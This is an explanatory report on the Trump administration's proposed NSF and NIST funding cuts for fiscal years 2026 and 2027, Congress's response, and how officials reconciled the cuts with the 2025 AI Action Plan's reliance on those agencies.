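# How the Trump administration justified science-funding cuts alongside the 2025 AI Action Plan

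## The budget request, the AI Action Plan and the officials behind them

In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by more than a quarter. In July it published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the AI Action Plan), a strategy for keeping the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. The plan relies on both agencies, but officials presented the cuts as compatible with it. Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026, and the administration proposed similar ones that April.

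NSF funds basic research and education in the nonmedical sciences and engineering, largely through grants to universities. It provides an especially large share of federal support in mathematics, computer science and the social sciences. NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards in its own laboratories. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models.

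Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the president's annual spending proposal, or budget request. Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and co-wrote the AI Action Plan. Kratsios signed the plan with David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. OSTP has some influence on spending through the joint memorandum on research priorities that it and OMB send to agencies, but OMB sets the figures.

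### How a budget request becomes law

A budget request has no legal force. Each agency drafts its own research budget, and OMB reviews, revises and approves the draft before the president sends the full request to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a March presentation by the institute's budget and policy chiefs, shows that the Commerce Department first adjusts NIST's draft to the administration's priorities, and OMB then does the same. An agency's published request is therefore the administration's decision, and it may differ considerably from what the agency's scientists would have sought.

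Congress then writes 12 appropriations bills, which provide the money. One of them, the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, covers both NSF and NIST. A subcommittee in each chamber drafts its version, the full committee votes on it, and the House and Senate must agree on a single text for the president to sign. Congress does not have to start from the president's numbers. If the president has not signed a bill by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins, Congress can pass a stopgap (a "continuing resolution"), which generally keeps funding at existing levels. Without a stopgap, agencies must suspend nonessential work.

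Congress also passes authorizations, which set spending targets but supply no money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026 (FY2026), which runs from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. That is more than four times the administration's request. It is also about twice NSF's recent funding, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the proposed cut.

### The request of May 2025

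Vought began the FY2026 budget process on 2 May 2025 with a letter to Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee. In the letter and its tables, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) proposed cutting non-defense spending by $163 billion, or 22.6%, and raising defense spending by 13% to $1.01 trillion. NSF's budget would fall from $8.8 billion to $3.9 billion. Among the major agencies in the tables, only the State Department and its international programs faced a larger percentage cut. NIST would lose $325 million. Vought's office gave its reasons in a few lines per program, mostly objecting to climate, diversity and low-priority research. It promised to keep NSF's funding for AI and quantum research at current levels.

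The National Science Foundation's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) gave the details on 30 May. It asked for $3.903 billion, which it described as a "strategic alignment of resources in a constrained fiscal environment". It would cut the agency's main research account by 58%, to just under $3.0 billion. It would also cut the education account by 75% and make it part of the research account.

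Sources give different percentages for the proposed NSF cut. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) puts it at 56.9%, measured from the $9.060 billion that Congress appropriated for FY2025. OMB puts it at 55.8%, measured from $8.826 billion. OMB left out $234 million for building large research facilities because NSF could not spend it. Congress had designated that money as emergency spending, which agencies can use only if the president agrees to the designation, and Trump refused in March 2025, saying the need was not an emergency. A third figure, 55.3%, comes from government-wide tables that count only research and development, which at NSF would have dropped from $7.0 billion to $3.1 billion.

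The choice of baseline matters much more for NIST. Its request of $831.9 million was $325 million (28%) below FY2025 but $628 million (43%) below FY2024. The FY2024 total of $1,460 million included $303 million for earmarks, which are projects added by members of Congress. The FY2025 total had no earmarks and left every other line unchanged, at $1,157 million. The 43% figure therefore includes money that was gone before Vought wrote his letter, and 28% is the fairer measure of what the administration proposed for NIST's regular programs. Of the $325 million, $175 million would have come from ending the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps American manufacturers adopt new technology, and $150 million from cutting NIST's laboratory programs by 17.5%.

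All of these figures were public well before the White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Trump had ordered the plan in January, with a deadline of 180 days, so the officials who prepared the budget knew an AI strategy was coming, but they could not cite its finished recommendations as a guide to what they had kept. The Senate Appropriations Committee had also approved a bill with $9.0 billion for NSF on 17 July, before the plan's release.

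### What the AI Action Plan expects of NSF and NIST

The plan consists largely of short lists of "recommended policy actions", most of them with one or more agencies named as responsible. NSF and NIST appear throughout the part on innovation, and NIST again in the parts on infrastructure and international security. Their main tasks are these:

- AI research. NSF and CAISI are to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on a program in interpretability (finding out why a model produces the output it does), control, and robustness against attack. NSF, NIST and the Energy Department are to invest in automated laboratories that researchers can operate remotely. OSTP is to write a new national research strategy that gives priority to basic advances in AI.
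- Shared computing. The plan calls for expanding the National AI Research Resource, a pilot under NSF's leadership through which academics use computers, models and data from government and companies. Technology firms are to contribute more, and the government is to prepare a "lean" permanent operation.
- Datasets. NSF and the Energy Department are to set up secure computing environments in which approved users can apply AI to restricted federal data. NSF is also to open an online portal for its National Secure Data Service, a demonstration project for access to such data. Researchers who have released good datasets are to get credit for it when they apply for new grants.
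- Evaluation. NIST is to publish guidance that helps federal agencies test their own AI systems, and to lead work with NSF and others on the science of measuring what models can do. NSF and the Energy Department are to invest in testbeds for trying out AI under realistic conditions. CAISI is to examine leading models for national security risks and Chinese models for censorship.
- Standards. NIST is to bring companies and academics together in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to speed up national standards for AI. It is also to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, by removing references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change.

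The plan has no budget table, cost estimates or request for appropriations, and its recommendations to invest do not specify amounts. As an executive strategy, it could not have provided funds, since only Congress can appropriate them. Some of the tasks cost little, such as those NIST can carry out by revising a document or holding a meeting with its existing staff. Automated laboratories, testbeds and secure computing centers need equipment and people every year, and the agencies depend on their annual appropriations to pay for them.

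The administration did propose a specific sum later, in its FY2027 request, which would have raised CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. A second *NIST Budget Update*, from June (Gates and Szakal, 2026), ties this increase to the AI Action Plan by name. The FY2027 request would also have lowered NIST's total laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

### What Congress enacted

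The House Appropriations Committee's bill of September 2025 proposed $7.0 billion for NSF, less than its Senate counterpart did but $3.1 billion more than the administration wanted. The two chambers had not agreed on a text when FY2026 began, and funding lapsed until 12 November, when Trump signed a stopgap that kept NSF at its FY2025 level through 30 January. He signed the full-year law on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law combined the Commerce, Justice, Science bill with the energy and water bill and the interior and environment bill.

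NSF received $8.75 billion, which was 124% more than the request but $310 million, or about 3%, less than Congress had appropriated for FY2025. It was less than 1% below the $8.826 billion that NSF was actually able to spend in FY2025. However, an appropriation only authorizes spending, and the Congressional Research Service warned in April 2026 that reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff losses could affect how agencies used their appropriations.

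NIST's total rose by 60%, from $1,157 million to $1,847.1 million, but its laboratories got slightly less. The only lines to grow were earmarks, which returned and accounted for $663.2 million of the new total, and maintenance and repairs at NIST's own sites, which rose by $40.2 million. The increase therefore went to buildings and outside projects rather than federal standards research. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the administration had wanted to close, kept its $175 million. The laboratory account, which pays for NIST's research and its work on standards, fell by $13.3 million, or 1.6%, to $843.9 million. Gates and Szakal planned to protect cybersecurity, communications, and measurement and standards work on critical and emerging technologies, and to spread the loss over other areas.

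### FY2027

The administration sent Congress its FY2027 request on 3 April 2026. The administration asked for about $4 billion for NSF, less than half the amount enacted ten weeks earlier, and $854 million for NIST, which is 28% below the FY2026 level, excluding earmarks.

House Republicans again chose a middle course. Their subcommittee recommended $7 billion for NSF on 30 April, 20% below FY2026, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. The full committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May, O'Toole reported in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. McKenzie (2026), in *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, found that cuts across the bill's science agencies were far smaller than the White House had sought. NIST's laboratories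 are an exception, as the House proposed $725.4 million for them, slightly less than the administration did.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its FY2027 bills on 12 November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republican majority, lists $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST, and gives leadership in AI as one purpose of the money.

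| Millions of dollars | NSF | NIST, total | NIST, without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 enacted | 9,060 | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 |
| FY2025 enacted | 9,060 (8,826 available) | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 |
| FY2026 request | 3,903 | 831.9 | 831.9 |
| FY2026 enacted | 8,750 | 1,847.1 | 1,183.9 |
| FY2027 request | about 4,000 | 854.0 | 854.0 |
| FY2027 House committee | 7,000 | 1,299.8 | 1,025.2 |
| FY2027 Senate committee | 8,800 | about 1,100 | not specified |

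At the start of December 2026, none of these FY2027 figures had become law. A stopgap was keeping agencies open through 11 December, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, judged another stopgap the most likely outcome. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected it to run until February or March. The administration had reportedly suggested 31 March, while some Democrats preferred a date in February. Another stopgap would keep NSF and NIST funding at roughly FY2026 levels until Congress passes the full-year bills.

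## The argument that science spending was wasteful or yielded too little

Vought and Kratsios criticized federal science spending on different grounds. Vought wanted a smaller non-defense budget and objected to some of the subjects agencies had funded. Kratsios argued that research now yields fewer breakthroughs for the money than it used to. His argument is mostly about how agencies should spend, and it supports a smaller budget only with further assumptions.

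### Vought's reasons

Vought told Congress that the request followed a "rigorous, line-by-line review" of FY2025 spending. He wrote that the review had found too much money going to nonprofits and universities "committed to radical gender and climate ideologies". He had also considered whether state or local governments could provide each service better. He expected the savings to help balance the budget over ten years, while spending on defense and border security grew.

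None of these reasons concerns how much science the money produced. Neither do most of the reasons given for the biggest science cut in the request, $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The Office of Management and Budget complained of wasteful spending, risky research and lost public trust at NIH, and said the agency had "grown too big and unfocused".

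OMB named climate research, clean energy, "woke" social, behavioral and economic sciences, and low-priority areas of science as areas to cut at NSF. Hiar (2025) noted in *Trump proposes smallest National Science Foundation budget in decades* that NSF's budget had last been as small as the proposed one in fiscal 2001. A fact sheet accompanying the budget proposal, "Cuts to Woke Programs", stated that NSF no longer funded "speculative research on impacts from extreme climate scenarios" or "niche social studies". OMB accused NIST of advancing a "radical climate agenda".

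### What the cuts consisted of

The subjects that OMB named account for at most about half of the NSF cut. OMB divided most of the reduction into cuts of $3.5 billion to general research and education and $1.1 billion to "broadening participation", programs to bring underrepresented groups into science, according to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *Trump Administration Issues “Skinny” FY 2026 Budget Outline with Proposed Cuts*.

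Under the National Science Foundation's budget request, the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences would have lost $196 million, or 3.8% of the total cut of $5.157 billion. Several directorates fund climate and clean-energy research, so NSF tracks each subject with a crosscut, a table that adds up spending across the agency. Including the reductions in both crosscuts raises the share to at most 27%, and including OMB's $1.1 billion for broadening participation raises it to about half. The real share is smaller because these totals overlap. For example, a social scientist's grant to study how towns adapt to floods could count under both social science and climate.

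That leaves at least $2.6 billion. Engineering would have lost 75% of its funding, and mathematics and the physical sciences 67%. Only OMB's last category, "low priority areas of science", could cover cuts like these, and OMB did not say which areas it meant. NSF did explain its choice between two telescopes costing billions of dollars each. It said it could not afford to support both, so it would continue with the Giant Magellan Telescope and commit no more money to the Thirty Meter Telescope. It also kept some programs for particular groups and places, including $56.5 million for historically Black colleges and $107.7 million for states that win little research funding.

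Kratsios (2026) later gave a figure more favorable to Vought's argument. In *Science*, a July report to the president subtitled "A New Golden Age", he wrote that more than a quarter of new NSF grants focused on diversity, equity and inclusion by 2024, up from a fraction of 1% in 2021. Even if that count is right and those grants held a proportionate share of the money, ending all of them would explain only about half of a 57% cut.

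The climate objection applies even less well to NIST. More than half of the agency's proposed cut came from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and the rest from its laboratory programs, including work on measurement and standards. In his July 2026 report, Kratsios called for rebuilding American manufacturing and expanding regional manufacturing institutes.

The fiscal argument does not depend on whether research is useful, because someone who wants a smaller government can decide to give up useful research too. But the general need to save does not explain why Vought proposed to cut NSF by about two and a half times the 22.6% average cut to non-defense spending.

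### Kratsios's argument about productivity

Kratsios made his case on 19 May 2025, between Vought's letter and NSF's detailed request. Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Papers and patents across the sciences have become less disruptive since 1980.
2. More money has not bought more discovery. Biomedical budgets have soared since the 1990s, but new drug approvals have stayed flat or fallen, and it takes more researchers to get the same results.
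3. Industry now spends more than three times as much on research and development (R&D) as the federal government. It also pays for more basic research of its own than the government funds at universities.
4. Agencies can therefore concentrate public money on basic research and the national interest, and they should aim it more precisely, with prizes, partnerships and clearer strategic targets.

He did not say that the public research budget should shrink. He came closest when he said that spending more on the wrong things is far worse than spending less on the right ones, and when he referred to "a period of fiscal constraints". His four claims support Vought's numbers only if the cuts would fall on the least valuable research, and if either companies would pay for whatever was worth keeping or a system with declining yields gets little from its next dollar.

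Kratsios spent the rest of the speech on scientists' conduct. He asked for a return to "Gold Standard Science", meaning research that is reproducible, transparent, falsifiable, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative across disciplines, and skeptical of its own assumptions. It should also undergo unbiased peer review, accept negative results and avoid conflicts of interest. His main example of research that fell short was a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers had shown by 2012 that they could not reproduce its findings, but the journal retracted it only in December 2023, after more than 800 citations. He also blamed a "closed-ranks attitude" among experts for pandemic school closures, and he called diversity programs a threat to diversity of thought.

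The Alzheimer's case shows how money can be wasted. But his remedy was for scientists to check each other's work more often, which costs money. In the July 2026 report, Kratsios recommended investing in continuous replication and in AI tools to verify results. Gold Standard Science is therefore an argument about which research to fund and how to do it, and it does not justify cutting total funding.

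### Has science slowed down?

Researchers measure disruptiveness through citations. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, and low if they usually cite the two together. The average score can fall without any drop in the number of important discoveries, because it falls when routine papers increase faster than exceptional ones. Critics of the measure add that authors now list more references, which alone can lower scores. The trend covers papers from all types of funders, so it cannot show that NSF's grants in particular have become less valuable.

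The evidence on research productivity is stronger. Economists define it, as Ritter explains in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (2026), as the growth that a given amount of research produces:

research productivity = growth rate of output ÷ number of researchers

The number of American researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s, but growth in GDP per person has slowed from about 2.5% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 2% between 1974 and 1999 and 1.4% since 2000. Computer chips are the best-known example from a single industry. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady pace, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to a finding Kratsios cited. That implies research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

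"Less productive" here means that steady percentage growth takes more and more effort. Because the formula uses growth rates, research can become less productive even while the gains are very large. One doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a recent one adds billions.

Much of this evidence also comes from industries that pay for most of their own research. Kratsios cited "Eroom's law", under which the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of pharmaceutical R&D has halved about every nine years since 1950. He repeated the general claim in an October 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen in the *New York Times*. In *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) considered the evidence for a slowdown weak but accepted it for the sake of argument. Donovan replied that private sources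 now supply about three-quarters of research funding, so any slowdown happened in a mostly private system. It is hard to see how that record could justify cutting the publicly funded quarter in particular.

Economists disagree about the cause. Many think ideas are getting harder to find, either because earlier scientists made the easier discoveries or because newcomers must learn more before they can contribute. If so, the country needs more research to keep growing at the same rate. Kratsios acknowledged this explanation but rejected it as too pessimistic. He recalled that a professor once told Max Planck that physics was nearly complete, and that Planck's work later helped overturn the physics of the time.

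Kratsios blamed institutions instead, and he had evidence for that too. The government added at least 270 requirements to research grants between 1991 and January 2025, and in a study he cited, paperwork took up almost half the hours scientists spent on federally funded projects. Investigators also produce more successes, and more failures, when their funding lasts longer and allows for early failure. These findings support changing how agencies award grants. They would support a smaller budget only if the government could cut the paperwork without cutting the research, but canceling a grant ends the research along with the paperwork.

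The economist Benjamin Jones has pointed to falling public research funding as another possible cause, since growth slowed during the same decades in which that funding shrank as a share of GDP. This explanation would mean that the government has been spending too little. The overlap does not prove causation, especially since private research grew at the same time. But it weakens the second of Kratsios's claims, because federal research budgets grew in dollars while shrinking relative to the economy.

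### Average returns and the next dollar

Even a real decline in research productivity would not show that the next dollar is wasted. Suppose the first $100 of research produces $1,000 in benefits, the next $100 produces $500 and the third $100 produces $300. Spending has tripled while benefits have risen by only 80%, and the average return has fallen from $10 per dollar to $6. But the third $100 still produces three times its cost, so cutting it would leave the public worse off.

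A high average return on research does not prove that more spending would be worthwhile. Judging a cut requires an estimate of what happens when funding changes. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes budget proposals for Congress, published one in July 2026. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) models a change of $30 billion a year in nondefense research funding, lasting ten years. It gives equal weight to two methods. One treats research as a stock of capital that raises productivity across the economy, and the other traces the funding to the researchers it employs and trains.

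| Effect of cutting one dollar of federal R&D | If the savings reduce borrowing | If the savings pay for other spending |
|---|---|---|
| GDP lost over 10 years | $0.49 | $0.36 |
| GDP lost over 30 years | $3.64 | $3.90 |
| Reduction in deficits over 30 years | $2.13 | $0.09 |

The figures are in present value, which gives less weight to later gains and losses. They give Vought's fiscal argument some support. A cut reduces deficits even after slower growth lowers tax revenue, partly because it also lowers interest costs. But the deficit hardly changes if the money goes to other programs. In both cases the economy loses much more than a dollar for each dollar cut, though most of the loss comes after the first decade, beyond the period most budget debates cover. NSF also spends its basic research money slowly, paying out less than a fifth in the year Congress provides it and the rest over about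 seven years.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found even higher returns, of 140% to 210% a year, according to Ritter. This is not fully independent support, because Campbell and colleagues relied heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens's work. Most of the variation in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data came from changes in NASA's budget, which made up only about 13% of nondefense research spending in 2024. Their results were similar without NASA, though less precise. Neither set of estimates gives a separate return for NSF or NIST.

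The cuts would lose less than these averages suggest if officials could tell in advance which projects were worst and drop those first. Campbell and colleagues note that peer reviewers' scores predict later results to some extent. But they found no strong sign that larger changes in funding have disproportionately larger or smaller effects, and they cite evidence that results are hard to foresee. For example, extra NIH money for one disease is at least as likely to lead to drug patents for other diseases as for that one. OMB described its targets by subject and did not estimate what the research would yield.

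### Private money and basic research

Kratsios was right that industry's role has grown. Businesses now fund about a third of the country's basic research, up from 19% in 2000, according to Donovan. But Campbell and colleagues found that public and private research spending tend to rise and fall together, so a federal cut would probably reduce private research as well.

Companies also choose different subjects, paying for early-stage work in fields close to their business, such as AI and quantum computing. Donovan contrasts this with research on the venom of the Gila monster, a desert lizard. No company had a reason to start that research, but it eventually contributed to a new class of obesity drugs.

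These limits matter because Kratsios wanted the government to concentrate on basic research, where private money is least reliable, but the budget request would cut it. The Democratic minority on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Vought that federal funding for basic research would fall by a third in FY2026, from $45 billion to about $30 billion. Donovan accepts the administration's claim to have proposed the largest R&D budget in history, but most of that money is for defense, where most of the work is developing new equipment. OMB could have maintained funding for basic research within a smaller civilian budget by cutting other things more deeply, but it did not.

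### The fuller case of 2026

By July 2026 Kratsios had softened the claim that more money had not led to more discovery. He wrote that federal science "continues to generate a high return on investment" and that government research funding had "rightly grown" since 1945. He now complained that NIH's results had not increased in proportion to its budget, as one would expect under diminishing returns.

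Most of his recommendations would change who receives grants and how. He wanted agencies to let a single reviewer champion an unusual proposal, to run controlled experiments on their own funding methods, and to support independent research teams outside universities through programs such as NSF's new X-Labs. He also wanted more help for young scientists, who now receive their first major NIH grant in their early forties on average. A year earlier, the administration had proposed ending NSF's main grant program for early-career faculty, according to AERA's *FY 2026 Budget Request Includes Deep Cuts for Federal Research Agencies*.

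One can accept his diagnosis and still oppose the cuts. *US Science System Needs Reform, Not Arbitrary Funding Cuts* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, agrees that innovation has become less productive but argues that less funding would make this worse. Clancy's *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?* (2026) quotes at length Ari Schulman of *The New Atlantis*, who thinks the administration has been telling two stories about science at once, one about better research and freer scientists and the other about cracking down on diversity programs and elite universities.

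Kratsios's argument about accountability combines both charges. In the July report, he objected that scientists who receive federal grants also review each other's proposals, and that agencies face no penalty for rejecting a breakthrough. He argued that elected officials should decide how to allocate public money, while scientists remain free to design the research. He raised accountability again in his interview with Cowen. The argument concerns who should control research funding, and would apply to a budget of any size. ITIF reports that OMB has since proposed giving political appointees more say over which proposals receive grants. A Senate Republican spending bill would temporarily block the change.

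## The claim that AI research was protected within smaller budgets

Vought and Kratsios both wanted the government to focus its research money on national priorities, with AI first among them. OMB wrote in its summary of the May 2025 request that the budget "maintains funding" for AI and quantum research at "key agencies", according to Washington Technology's *Here are the tech takeaways from Trump’s budget proposal* (2025). Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY26 Budget Outline* (2025) noted that OMB gave no specifics and that the funding levels it did list did not seem to reflect this priority.

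"Maintained" or "protected" could mean at least four things here:

- The same dollars. AI research gets as much money as before.
- The same purchasing power. The money also rises enough to cover inflation.
- A larger share. AI makes up more of an agency's budget, whatever the amount.
- An intact base. The students, computers and neighboring fields that AI research depends on keep their support.

OMB's sentence promises only the first. The AI Action Plan's research goals depend heavily on the last.

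### NSF's AI funding

The National Science Foundation is the best place to test the claim because it publishes a total for AI funding across its programs. Under the FY2026 request, that total would have risen 3.1% from its FY2024 level, from $635.65 million to $655.23 million. Quantum research would have gained $1 million, for a total of $231.15 million. The Office of Management and Budget therefore kept its promise in dollar terms, compared with FY2024.

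OMB had promised "current levels" of AI funding, and the current year was FY2025. NSF had not settled its FY2025 figures in May 2025, so its FY2026 request marked that column "TBD". Ten months later, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) put planned AI funding for FY2025 at $965.18 million, which would make the $655.23 million in the FY2026 request a cut of 32%.

The 32% figure may exaggerate the loss. Between FY2024 and FY2025, NSF's AI funding rose by 52% and its quantum funding by 59%, although its total budget shrank. NSF may have moved that much money into the two fields, or it may have started counting more of its existing grants under them. If it changed how it counted, the 32% comes from comparing a broad count for FY2025 with a narrower one in the request.

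Even compared with FY2024, the request would have supported slightly less AI research at NSF after inflation. The 3.1% increase covers two years, so it keeps up with prices only if inflation stays below about 1.5% a year. Inflation was above the Federal Reserve's 2% target when OMB wrote the request. At 2%, the AI budget would have lost 0.9% of its purchasing power, and at 3% it would have lost 2.8%. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) made the same point about level funding in general.

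AI passes the third test. Its share of NSF's budget would have risen from 7.0% to 16.8%, because funding for everything else at the agency would have fallen by 61.4%. This shows that the administration preferred AI to other subjects, but a rising share is a poor measure of how much AI research NSF could support. If NSF had also cut AI funding in half, with the same cuts elsewhere, AI's share would still have grown to 8.9%.

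The money would also have moved between fields:

| NSF's AI funding by directorate, millions of dollars | FY2024 | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information science | 342.18 | 284.54 | −57.64 |
| Biology | 20.00 | 50.00 | +30.00 |
| Geosciences, including polar programs | 1.95 | 24.20 | +22.25 |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 | +17.00 |
| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 | +5.39 |
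| Social, behavioral and economic sciences | 12.42 | 15.00 | +2.58 |
| Technology partnerships, education and other | 108.23 | 108.23 | 0 |
| Total | 635.65 | 655.23 | +19.58 |

The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), NSF's main funder of computing research, would have lost a sixth of its AI money, and its share of the AI total would have dropped from 54% to 43%. The largest gains would have gone to biology and the geosciences, where researchers mostly use AI as a tool for studying something else. The request therefore appears to shift money toward applications, although the table does not separate research on AI from research that uses it, and some mathematicians work on AI theory. Such a shift fits the AI Action Plan's goal of speeding up science with AI better than its goal of making models easier to interpret and control, which is largely a problem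 for computer scientists.

### People, computing and neighboring fields

CISE's total budget would have fallen by 65%, from $989 million to $346 million. Its non-AI funding would have fallen by about 90%, from $647 million to $62 million. That money pays for research in areas such as networks, software, security and the theory of algorithms, which AI systems also rely on.

The boundary between AI and other computing is blurry. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's FY2026 request, includes computer chips, cybersecurity and software engineering in the agency's plans for AI research, and NSF warned there that its AI figures may overlap with other topics. CISE also planned to spend $96 million on shared research infrastructure but had only $62 million outside AI, so at least $34 million of the infrastructure spending must count as AI. Computer scientists in other fields could use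 some of that infrastructure, but the spending would leave less money for AI research grants.

The pattern is similar in a broader category of spending. NSF's part of the government's networking and information technology research program, which covers most federal computing research, would have fallen 53.5%, from $1,766 million to $821 million. In mathematics and the physical sciences, the program would have received $90.07 million, down from $217.5 million in FY2024. That is exactly the amount for AI in those fields, so AI was apparently the only part of their computing research that would have remained. Funding for microelectronics and semiconductor research would have fallen 54%.

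Within CISE, advanced manufacturing, wireless technology and microelectronics would each have lost 65.0% of their funding, the same percentage as the whole directorate. That suggests NSF protected AI and quantum research and then applied a formula to much of the rest, rather than judging which parts of computing mattered most to AI.

The National Science Foundation also estimated how many people its programs would support:

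| People supported by NSF | FY2024 | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 60,400 | 16,900 | −72% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 5,500 | 1,000 | −82% |
| Graduate students | 41,500 | 12,400 | −70% |
| Undergraduates | 37,300 | 8,000 | −79% |

NSF did not break these estimates down by field. Students already working on AI grants might have been relatively safe, since funding for those grants was nearly level. The losses would have fallen mainly on other fields, but AI researchers also come from those fields. NSF listed mathematics, linguistics, psychology, economics and philosophy among the disciplines that its AI research would bring together. The effect on the country's total number of graduate students would have been smaller than the table suggests, because NSF supports only about 4% of American graduate students in science and engineering.

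The proposed budget also implied that 7% of competitive proposals would succeed, down from 23% in FY2024, according to Duke University's *White House Releases Full FY26 Budget Request*. The 7% figure is an average for the whole agency, and AI proposals would probably have done better.

The request included $201 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, whose supercomputer, Horizon, will be the largest dedicated to open research in NSF's portfolio. NSF also planned to continue the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. But the request would have cut CISE's funding for existing networking and computing services by 58%, from $197 million to $83 million.

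### NIST's argument that cuts would help AI

NIST went further than OMB by presenting its cuts as a way to pay for AI. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* said that reducing laboratory programs would "allow NIST to invest" in priorities such as AI and quantum science. NIST gave the same reason for cutting its standards coordination and central computer support.

An agency can increase AI funding while its total budget shrinks. For example, it could end $10 million of low-priority work, return $8 million to the Treasury and move $2 million to AI. NIST's budget submission names work to reduce or end, including programs in greenhouse gas measurement, firearm forensics, nanomaterials and health technology testing. But under proposed program increases, it lists only "No increases requested." Its explanation of the laboratory cuts gives no amount for AI before or after them.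 NIST could have moved money to AI within its remaining programs, but the submission does not show that it planned to.

NIST's laboratory programs would have lost 556 of their 2,499 positions, or 22%. Some of these were already vacant, so fewer than 556 people would have had to leave. NIST also expected to spend less on cybersecurity and privacy because its workforce had shrunk in 2025. Staff matter especially at NIST because its main tasks under the AI Action Plan, such as writing guidance and developing tests, are mostly expert work. NIST did promise to keep a "core competency" in the measurement science behind AI and other new technologies.

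### The Energy and Defense departments

The Energy Department's Office of Science funds research at universities and national laboratories and operates some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. AIP's *The Week of May 5, 2025* (2025) reported that OMB proposed cutting the office's budget by 14%, to $7.1 billion. OMB's promise about AI was vaguer here than at NSF. It wrote that the budget "maintains U.S. competitiveness in priority areas", including AI and high-performance computing, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *White House Releases FY2026 Discretionary Budget Proposal*. Washington Technology interpreted this as level funding, but an agency can spend less and still consider itself competitive. For quantum research, The Quantum Insider's *White House Budget Preserves Quantum Funding, But Signals Caution on Emerging Tech* (2025) found continued support but no new programs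 or plans for growth.

The fuller budget documents released in late May and June gave more support to OMB's claim. Lewis-Burke, a firm that represents universities in Washington, concluded that the request would generally spare AI and quantum research from major cuts and increase funding for some programs.

Congress soon added money outside the annual budget. A tax and spending law enacted on 4 July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The law also gave $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, for national security work using AI. Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the department's program for AI in science, in November 2025.

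Defense research was the other possible source of support. The Congressional Research Service found that the FY2026 request signaled a shift in research funding from civilian agencies to the military, and that Congress largely followed the request for military research. Some of that money goes to AI, and the Pentagon also funds university research. But the military chooses projects for their use in defense, so its funding would not automatically replace an NSF grant for, say, machine learning theory.

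### The case for choosing priorities

The administration's best reply is that if the total must shrink, prioritizing AI means cutting other research, and holding AI funding roughly level while the rest falls by 61% is a strong commitment. NSF does not have to fund all AI research, since the Energy and Defense departments also fund it and companies spend far more. NSF similarly described its request as a choice of investments that "complement private-sector R&D".

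This reply is a persuasive defense of AI's place within a smaller budget, but a less convincing account of where public money adds the most. Companies already invest heavily in AI, so an agency trying to complement them might protect mathematics or basic physics first. NSF answered that public funding supports fundamental AI research that serves the public interest, while companies respond to near-term market demand. That is a good reason to fund AI at universities, but it makes the proposed cut to CISE's AI funding harder to explain.

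Vought and Kratsios jointly set out their approach in a September 2025 memorandum on research priorities for FY2027. University of Washington's *Trump administration releases FY27 research priorities document* (2025) lists the memorandum's five main priorities: critical and emerging technologies, energy, security, health and biotechnology, and space. AI is listed first among the emerging technologies in the text published by the White House (2025). The two officials asked agencies to support new AI designs, more efficient use of data, and research on making AI systems interpretable, controllable and secure. They also wanted better evaluation methods and more scientific datasets for training models. Much of this repeats the AI Action Plan.

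Vought and Kratsios also wrote in the memorandum that programs "may require reorganization to address changes in funding levels" and that agencies should consolidate them where necessary to focus on "high-value" research. They did not define "high-value" beyond asking for work that fits an agency's core mission and produces meaningful outcomes.

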